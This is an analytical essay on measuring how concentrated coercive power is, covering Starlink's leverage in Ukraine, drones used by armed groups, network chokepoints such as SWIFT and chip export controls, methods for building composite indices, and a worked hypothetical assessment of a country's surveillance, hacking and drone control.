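SpaceX's Starlink network provides satellite internet through portable terminals. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, SpaceX switched on service in Ukraine and began sending terminals at the government's request. Ukrainian units came to depend on Starlink to direct artillery, send video from drones and talk to headquarters. Poland, the United States and other donors paid for much of the equipment and service, but SpaceX decided where the terminals would work.

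Accounts differ on how Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, used that power. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea in September 2022, and that this stopped an attack by Ukrainian sea drones on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk also said American sanctions prevented him from activating Starlink in Crimea without the government's approval, so the US government may have shared the power to withhold service there.

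In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident. According to its sources, Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in late September 2022, and troops trying to surround a Russian position lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk took away a service that soldiers were using in combat if Reuters is right, or declined to extend one if only the corrected Crimea account is true. Either way, a private citizen's decision affected a military operation, and counting Ukraine's drones would not have revealed that effect.

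The American government later gained more say over Starlink's use in Ukraine. The Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it had a contract with SpaceX for service there. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. If the report was accurate, the government was using a company's leverage for its own ends, much as it did with Anthropic's models.

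SpaceX can also withhold the service selectively. Its power to withhold service alarmed Ukraine in 2022 but helped it in February 2026. Russian troops had obtained terminals through intermediaries, so SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a register of approved terminals and blocked the rest.

Starlink's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace. In 2025 Eutelsat's OneWeb, the nearest European alternative, had about 650 satellites, compared with roughly 7,000 for Starlink. An army can't build a satellite network during a battle, though it can keep radios and fibre-optic cables in reserve.

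### Armed groups with cheap drones

Good evidence supports the claim that cheap technology disperses force. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from small commercial drones. General Raymond Thomas, the head of American special operations forces, said that about 70 drones were in the air on one day and that they nearly halted the Iraqi advance. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used drones and missiles to drive much of the world's container shipping away from the Red Sea. In Myanmar, rebels without an air force attacked army posts with drones they had adapted or built themselves.

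There is less evidence about armed groups' use of AI. Islamic State supporters have used AI-generated newsreaders in propaganda, and criminals have the free hacking tools described earlier, but well-documented cases of an armed group using AI to select targets are hard to find. Armed groups will most likely start with software that keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use this software, and it doesn't need a large model or a data centre.

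An armed group can have drones without controlling their supply. UN investigators and the research organisation Conflict Armament Research have traced many Houthi weapons to Iranian designs and parts, and to commercial components from elsewhere. In Myanmar, drones at first helped the rebels, but the army later bought Chinese drones and jamming equipment in quantities the rebels couldn't match, while tighter Chinese export controls made parts harder for the rebels to get.

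Suppose 200 armed groups fly equal numbers of drones, and all of them use flight controllers from four factories of equal size. The effective number of users is 200, and the effective number of manufacturers is four. If all four factories need export licences from one ministry, that ministry alone can cut off new supplies. It can't recall the drones already in use, though, and a group with six months of spare parts can keep flying for that long, or longer if it smuggles in more.

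Software gives manufacturers a faster way to control how their products are used. In early 2017 the Chinese drone maker DJI added no-fly zones covering parts of Iraq and Syria to its drones' software. Users could get round the restriction with modified software or home-made drones, so it probably hindered casual users more than determined ones.

Communications can be a worse weakness than parts. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had given its members exploded, followed by hand-held radios the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people and wounded thousands, including civilians. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the devices and sold them through front companies. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones, but this made it dependent on a supplier that Israel controlled.

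Cheap technology has spread the ability to disrupt and kill more widely than the ability to keep an organised force supplied and in contact. That is still a large change. Houthi attacks have forced shipping companies to send vessels around Africa, even though the Houthis depend on imported parts.

### Power from the centre of a network

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a supplier or host country gets this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks of finance, data and trade tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and officials able to give it orders, can then watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) and deny others access to it (the chokepoint effect).

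Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance, an example of the panopticon effect. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure, an example of the chokepoint effect. No count of American weapons would have included either power. Both also depended on a private body to carry out the surveillance or disconnection that governments required.

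Network analysts measure such positions using betweenness centrality, the average share of the shortest routes between other members of a network that pass through a given member. If ten banks connect only through one clearing house, all 45 pairs of banks depend on it, so its betweenness is 1 and each bank's is 0. Connecting a second clearing house to all ten banks cuts the first one's betweenness to 0.5 (counting only routes between banks). The banks then stay connected if either clearing house fails, provided the other can handle the traffic. But a government that can give orders to both clearing houses still controls every route.

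Cloud computing looks much like this second case. A government that divides its data among Amazon, Microsoft and Google is less exposed to a decision by one company, but all three must obey American law, so counting suppliers would overstate the government's independence. Farrell and Newman's theory also explains why a server's location matters. A foreign state may find it harder to seize a server in the customer's own country, but the company that runs the server may still be subject to that state's orders.

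Chips are the clearest case in AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington could restrict products that no American company had made. The Netherlands later limited exports of some of ASML's other machines.

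Using a chokepoint gives others a reason to get round it. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry, and smuggling has supplied a significant part of its computing power. China also has its own chokepoints, and in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and many weapons. It later suspended some of the restrictions as part of a truce with Washington. A chokepoint therefore gives a state less power over countries that can replace the supply or retaliate.

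Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so its developer can't cut off access to them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then have to target something else. Controls on the chips needed to run such a model, for example, would work more slowly than the letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

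A company can also use a chokepoint without a government's order. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. After a review, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services in September. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's content, so it used the chokepoint effect without the panopticon effect. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the data out within days of the first report, which suggests that the cut-off harmed it much less than it would have harmed a customer with nowhere else to go.

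## Combining the measures into one assessment

A legislator who wants to know whether coercive capability is becoming concentrated in a country faces dozens of figures on police searches, hacking tools, drones and suppliers. A composite index weights these figures and combines them into a single score. Composite indices are an established tool in public policy, but none is accepted for measuring the concentration of coercive capability.

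*Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power* (Höhn, 2011) compares 69 formulas for calculating national power, the oldest from 1741. They use between 2 and 236 variables, and the average rose from 13 to 28 after the internet arrived. The weights were arbitrary in 73 per cent of the formulas, which suggests that designers found it easier to add data than to justify how they combined it.

### How to build a composite index

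The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to combining measures. It sets out ten steps: define the concept, choose indicators, fill in missing data, study how the indicators relate to one another, put them on a common scale, weight and combine them, test the result, break it back down into its parts, compare it with other measures, and present it.

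The definition comes first because it determines what belongs in the index. An index of how few people control surveillance shouldn't include the number of cameras, which measures how much surveillance there is. JRC also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. If an index added a police force's surveillance budget to the number of people the force can trace, the force would look more powerful if it spent twice as much to trace the same number.

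Min-max scaling is probably the most common way to put indicators on one scale. It subtracts the lowest value in the group from each value and divides the result by the range, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose police in four cities can search 2, 4, 6 and 10 linked databases. Their scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the leading city increases its total to 42, the scores of the two middle cities fall to 0.05 and 0.1, even though their police can search as many databases as before.

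Min-max scaling also gives equal steps equal importance, which is wrong for the smallest sufficient group. Going from two people to one removes the only other person who could refuse, while going from twelve to eleven hardly matters. One divided by the size of the group would be a better score, because it rises by 0.5 when the group goes from two to one and by less than 0.01 when it goes from twelve to eleven.

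Weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, as JRC points out, and that includes equal weights. If an index has twelve indicators of surveillance, three of hacking and three of weapons, equal weights make surveillance two-thirds of the score. The designer may never have decided that surveillance matters most, and may just have found more data on it. Using two indicators that measure nearly the same thing also gives that thing extra weight, because it is counted twice. A high correlation between two indicators doesn't prove double counting, though, since different things can rise together.

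Designers test an index by recalculating it with other reasonable choices, such as leaving out an indicator or changing the weights, and seeing how far the results move. If a state ranks anywhere from 5th to 20th depending on those choices, publishing its rank as 12th would be misleading.

### The combining rule is a theory

Suppose a security service scores 0.9 for surveillance, 0.9 for hacking and 0.1 for weapons, where 1 means it can do everything a task requires. Another service scores 0.6 for all three.

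| Rule | Uneven service | Even service | When the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | A gain in one domain makes up for an equal loss in another |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | The task needs all three, and weakness in one makes the others less useful |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | The weakest domain sets the limit |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | Any one domain is enough |

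The uneven service is stronger under two of the rules and weaker under the other two. Choosing among the rules requires a view of how coercion works.

The rules are easier to interpret if each score is the service's chance of success in that domain. Suppose a third of the service's targets are vulnerable only to surveillance, a third only to hacking and a third only to force. The uneven service will succeed against 63 per cent of them, the arithmetic mean of its scores.

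Suppose the uneven service wants to crush a protest movement, which requires identifying the leaders, disabling their communications and controlling the streets. If success at each task is independent of the others, its chance of achieving all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the even service. The geometric mean is the cube root of this product, so it ranks the two services in the same order as their chances of success.

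The maximum is the right measure when any one method is enough, as when the service wants to ruin a journalist and could publish her messages, empty her bank account or arrest her. Even the maximum may be too low, because if the uneven service tries all three methods and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of at least one success is 99 per cent.

A group can also use one capability to gain another. Forethought warns that a group with powerful hacking systems could seize robots that the state's military has already deployed. In that case, the uneven service's score of 0.1 for weapons understates the risk, because the service scores 0.9 for hacking and could obtain weapons that way. Taking the maximum score is therefore usually the safer rule for an early warning.

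The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean can make a large difference. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* (Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) scored 27 countries on their resilience to AI-related threats to democracy. New Zealand came 10th with an arithmetic mean and 19th with a geometric mean, because its polarisation score was relatively weak. The ranking was almost always robust to the other choices tested.

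### The AI Power Disparity Index

The most detailed proposal for an index of power over AI comes from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. It would cover four groups, namely the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society, and describe the power that each has over each of the others. Kim and colleagues build on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power as a relationship in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. They describe A's power over B along six dimensions:

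- The bases are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or legal authority.
- The means are the ways A uses them, such as passing a law.
- The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- The degree is how far A can change the probability of each of those actions.
- The cost to A is what it takes to exert the influence.
- The cost to B is what B pays in response.

Another dimension of A's power is its domain, the number or importance of the actors subject to it. The index reflects the domain through the number of relationships it includes.

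The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how this would work. The Commerce Department's base was its authority over exports, its means was a letter, and the scope included Anthropic's decision to keep its models online. If there had been a 1 per cent chance that Anthropic would withdraw them anyway, and the letter made withdrawal almost certain, the degree was about 0.99. The department gave up little by sending the letter, while Anthropic could have lost a great deal by defying it.

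The cost to B needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues define it as the cost of complying in their text, but as the cost of refusing in the caption to their diagram. The difference matters because a high cost of refusing makes B more likely to give in, while a high cost of complying makes B more likely to resist.

The four groups have 12 one-way relationships, each measured on six dimensions, so the index would need at least 72 entries, and more if one group can affect several of another's actions. Kim and colleagues have not yet scored any of these entries, and they leave the final indicators, data sources and formula for later. They still judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and more capable models. That is a plausible reading of the trends, but all three are changes in resources, which are only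 one of the six dimensions.

They think one could combine an actor's relationships into an overall profile, but they call it futile to look for a single number that captures the actor's total power, because the dimensions may not be comparable. They would publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relationship and a written report. Despite its name, the proposal is closer to a large table than to a composite index. The aim would not be to eliminate every disparity, since governments, for example, should arguably have more power than companies to make regulations.

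Kim and colleagues recommend settling the details with the Delphi method. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers stabilise. Anonymity should make it easier for a campaigner to disagree with a famous computer scientist.

The index's main weakness for measuring coercive capability is that it treats "government" as one group. If a president takes control of the police from the courts and the legislature, the government's power over the technology sector may not change. Kim and colleagues accept that their groups are not monolithic and that a final version could divide them. But an index of 20 actors would have 380 one-way relationships and at least 2,280 entries, most of which experts would have to guess.

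### Other indices under way

Snell and colleagues have published scores for a different concept, the vulnerability of a country's democracy. Their pilot estimates this using 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 general ones, grouped under economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarisation. Scores run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark. The pilot leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, which Snell and colleagues hope to add, so its scores wouldn't reflect a president replacing officials with software that follows orders.

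An index closer to this subject may follow. *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025), a grant notice from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, describes a $157,565 award for a risk index of how AI enables power concentration under all types of government, including mature democracies. As of early December 2026, no scores from the index appear to be public. *Keir Reid*, Oxford AIGI's profile of the project's leader, now a research affiliate at Oxford, doesn't mention the index.

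### Three monopolists or one

Averaging a concentration index across domains doesn't show whether one person controls them all. Suppose the interior minister has all of a country's surveillance capability, the head of an intelligence agency has all its hacking capability, and a general has all its weapons. In another country, the president has all three. The Herfindahl index is 1 for every domain in both countries, so the average is 1 in both. CON gives the same result because it also equals 1 for a monopoly.

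The average misses what the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* calls "cross-domain power", meaning one group's power over several areas at once. To measure it, an assessor has to track who holds each share, for example by averaging each actor's shares across the domains before calculating the Herfindahl index. The three monopolists then hold a third each, which gives an index of 0.33, while the president holds the whole, which gives an index of 1.

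But this "pooled" index is also 0.33 if three rivals each have a third of every domain. Each rival could then act alone to some extent, whereas the minister, the agency head and the general need one another for anything that takes more than one kind of capability.

A further measure, the overlap, is the probability that a unit of capability drawn at random from one domain and a unit drawn at random from another belong to the same actor. For two domains, it is each actor's share of one multiplied by its share of the other, summed over all actors. For three domains, it is the average of the overlaps for the three possible pairs. This measure is only a proposal, adapted from the Herfindahl index.

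| Situation | Average Herfindahl index | Pooled Herfindahl index | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three monopolists, one domain each | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One monopolist in all domains | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rivals, a third of each domain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0 can still be dangerous. The general might threaten the other two into helping, or the agency head might hack the general's drones. And if the president can dismiss all three and they obey, the overlap is 0 if the assessor counts formal holders but 1 if they count the people who really give the orders.

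### A score, an estimate or a table

A single score is easy to publish and compare, but very different situations can produce the same one. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, yet stresses that the situation is fundamentally different from that of the civil rights era. The score alone doesn't show the rapid concentration of powers in the presidency that the report describes in President Trump's second term.

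Categories lose even more detail. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF announces the launch of the Tyranny Tracker, a new democracy index* (2026) introduces an index that classifies countries as democratic, hybrid authoritarian or fully authoritarian. A fully authoritarian country would stay in the same category if power passed from a junta of twelve to one man.

A latent-variable model, like the one Jin used for coup-proofing, suits indicators that all reflect one underlying condition. Control over coercive capability may not be a single condition, since a state can centralise its surveillance while its army stays divided.

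Statistical methods of this kind also tend to give little weight to an indicator that doesn't move with the rest. In the pilot by Snell and colleagues, the polarisation indicators were much less consistent with one another than the indicators in the other groups, which suggests that they don't measure one thing. Suppose nine indicators of control rise and fall together, while a tenth, which records who can change the software on every military drone, moves separately. A latent-variable model might give the tenth almost no weight, although control of that software could determine whether a coup succeeds.

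A table of separate indicators keeps information that a single score would lose, but it is harder to summarise, and politicians can quote whichever row suits them. The best compromise is probably a short table with a rule, fixed in advance, for combining its rows into one assessment. Latent-variable estimates are more useful within one domain, where many imperfect indicators measure the same thing.

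Whichever form an assessment takes, it should include ranges. Suppose two states have estimated concentration scores of 0.6 and 0.4, each with a standard error of 0.15. Their 95 per cent ranges overlap widely, but if the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about an 83 per cent chance that the first state's true value is higher. It would be fair to report that control is probably more concentrated in the first state, but not to drop the "probably" or to report no difference.

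### Validity and expert judgement

A measure is valid if it captures what its users think it captures. It can be tested against other evidence, but only if that evidence was not used to build it. Snell and colleagues report that the top ten countries in their index are all liberal democracies. This is weak evidence that the index is valid, because three-quarters of its indicators concern the health of democracy, and they included these partly so that authoritarian states would score worse.

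Assessors can test the measure by applying it to past cases in which the facts later came out, without being told how those cases ended. Testing whether it predicts power grabs that rely on AI would be a stronger test, but such power grabs are too rare for that to be practical.

Many of the relevant facts are not in any database, so assessors will have to ask experts. Suppose five experts estimate how many people must agree before a police force can search everyone's records, and answer 1, 1, 2, 12 and 12. The average is 5.6, which isn't close to any of their answers. The experts probably disagree about something specific, such as whether a panel of judges can really say no, and identifying that disagreement would be more useful than averaging. A Delphi process could do this, provided assessors don't press the experts to agree. Experts from the technology sector and government would also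 be rating their own employers, so assessors should report whether those experts' answers differ from everyone else's.

### Secrecy and missing data

Most methods for filling in missing data assume that, after accounting for other known facts, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what the value is. JRC warns that no statistical test can show when this assumption is false. It will often be false for data on coercive capability, because governments have the most reason to hide the information that would make them look worst.

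Ignoring missing scores is no better. Suppose a state scores 0.2 for concentration in surveillance and 0.2 in weapons, and conceals a score of 0.9 in hacking. Its average is 0.43 with the hidden score and 0.2 without it. Snell and colleagues chose not to penalise countries for missing indicators, which is understandable in a pilot but would reward concealment if governments cared about their scores. It is more honest to calculate the average using the lowest and highest possible values for the missing score, 0 and 1. The state's average would then be between 0.13 and 0.47, and the width of that range shows how much uncertainty the missing score creates.

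Missing information is also not always a sign of guilt. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the Netherlands to China, and finds that information about design and testing was scarce under every type of government. Investigators had uncovered more about the technical components of a policing platform in Xinjiang than about a private network of licence-plate cameras in the United States.

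A system's official purpose can also mislead. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system, to let metro passengers pay their fares, so an inventory of police technology might have left it out. According to the same study, by 2022 Sfera had led to the detention of 141 residents for taking part in protests.

### When the measure becomes a target

Once a score affects a government's reputation or access to technology, officials have a reason to improve it without making control any less concentrated. For example, a president could add eleven relatives to the list of officials who must approve a drone strike, or a defence ministry could split its drones into four commands that share software. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target.

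Human review is especially easy to fake. The Israeli military says analysts check the targets its Lavender system identifies in Gaza, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites journalists who found that analysts spent as little as 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. Police who search the American licence-plate network must record a reason, but many entries are too vague to audit. An indicator that measured only whether a review or a log existed would give both systems the top score.

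Assessors can make gaming harder by pairing each rule with evidence that it has an effect, such as how often reviewers reject a target, or by testing a system without notice. They could also keep some tests secret, though this conflicts with the transparency that the JRC considers essential. They could reasonably publish the indicators and the method for combining them, but not which searches or orders the auditors will examine.

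### A sample assessment

State C is a hypothetical country with an elected president, a national police force and an army with 5,000 armed drones. The assessment tests whether the president, alone or with one accomplice, could use surveillance, hacking or force against the opposition. As in earlier examples, people who could not refuse the same superior count as one person. The figures and thresholds are invented.

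| Indicator | Best estimate | Warning threshold | Status (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with linked records | 60% | Over 50% | Crossed (80%) |
| Time the systems would run without their engineers | 3 weeks | Over 6 months | Not crossed (70%) |
| Fewest people who can search an opponent's records | 3 | 2 or fewer | Not crossed (95%) |
| Fewest people who can have an opponent's phone hacked | 3 | 2 or fewer | Not crossed (90%) |
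| Fewest people who can send troops to occupy parliament | 4 | 2 or fewer | Not crossed (95%) |
| Fewest people who can change the software on every armed drone | 4 | 2 or fewer | Not crossed (80%) |

The verdict has three levels. It is "low" if no threshold has been crossed, "watch" if the only thresholds crossed are among the top two, and "alarm" if any of the other four has been crossed. The alarm rule works like a maximum, because any one of those four powers would be enough to seriously harm the opposition. State C's verdict is "watch". It has the means to follow most of its people, but at least three people who could refuse would have to cooperate.

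A leaked contract then shows that one presidential aide can approve a software update for all 5,000 drones. The last estimate falls from four people to one, and the verdict becomes "alarm". An index that counted the share of thresholds crossed would rise only from 0.17 to 0.33, which looks minor. If State C instead bought 20,000 cameras and linked the records of 90 per cent of its residents, the verdict would remain "watch", though any later abuse would be worse.

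Replacing one official can matter as much as changing the equipment. Suppose a judge must approve both searches and hacking, and the president replaces her with a loyalist. The number of independent people falls from three to two in both rows, so the verdict becomes "alarm" without any new law or technology.

Given the confidence levels, "watch" is less reassuring than it looks. The chances that the last four rows are wrong are 5, 10, 5 and 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those thresholds has already been crossed is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 35 per cent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent.

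Whether to act on a 35 per cent chance depends on how much worse it would be to miss a real danger than to order an unnecessary audit. If it would be nine times as bad, an audit is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10 per cent. State C should therefore have one now, starting with the drone software, where the assessors are least sure. If the auditors became 98 per cent confident that no two people could change the software, the overall chance would fall from 35 to about 20 per cent, which would still justify checking who can authorise hacking.

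### Who could collect the data

Longview Philanthropy included "situation monitoring" in its 2026 call for proposals, which closed on 2 July. It sought projects to track how governments use AI in critical functions, how leading companies change their internal policies, and how governments and these companies deal with each other, especially when they want to keep pressure or agreements secret. It suggested legal analysis and an independent team of analysts working from open sources.

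Such a team could do much of State C's assessment, using laws, contracts, court statistics and published chains of command to help establish who must approve a search or move troops. Journalists could also contribute. The Future of Life Institute has funded the news organisations CalMatters and The Markup to build datasets on who influences and controls AI development, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to investigate how developers gain power in politics, information and military systems.

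To find out who can change a drone's software, inspectors would need a legal right to enter the building and examine the system, and protection from dismissal by the officials they inspect. Developers could help by logging every change. Longview Philanthropy also suggests an independent registry of hashes of AI models. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anybody alters the file. Inspectors could use the registry to check that the army is running the version they tested, though it wouldn't show whether that version had a hidden loyalty. Longview warns that governments could misuse such tools to control how companies train their models.

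If assessors published the names of the officials whose refusal could stop a president, the president would know whom to replace. Assessors could instead publish the number of officials and the rules they follow, and leave the names with the inspectors. Readers would then be unable to see whether the same three people appear in every row, so the inspectors should also publish whether they do.
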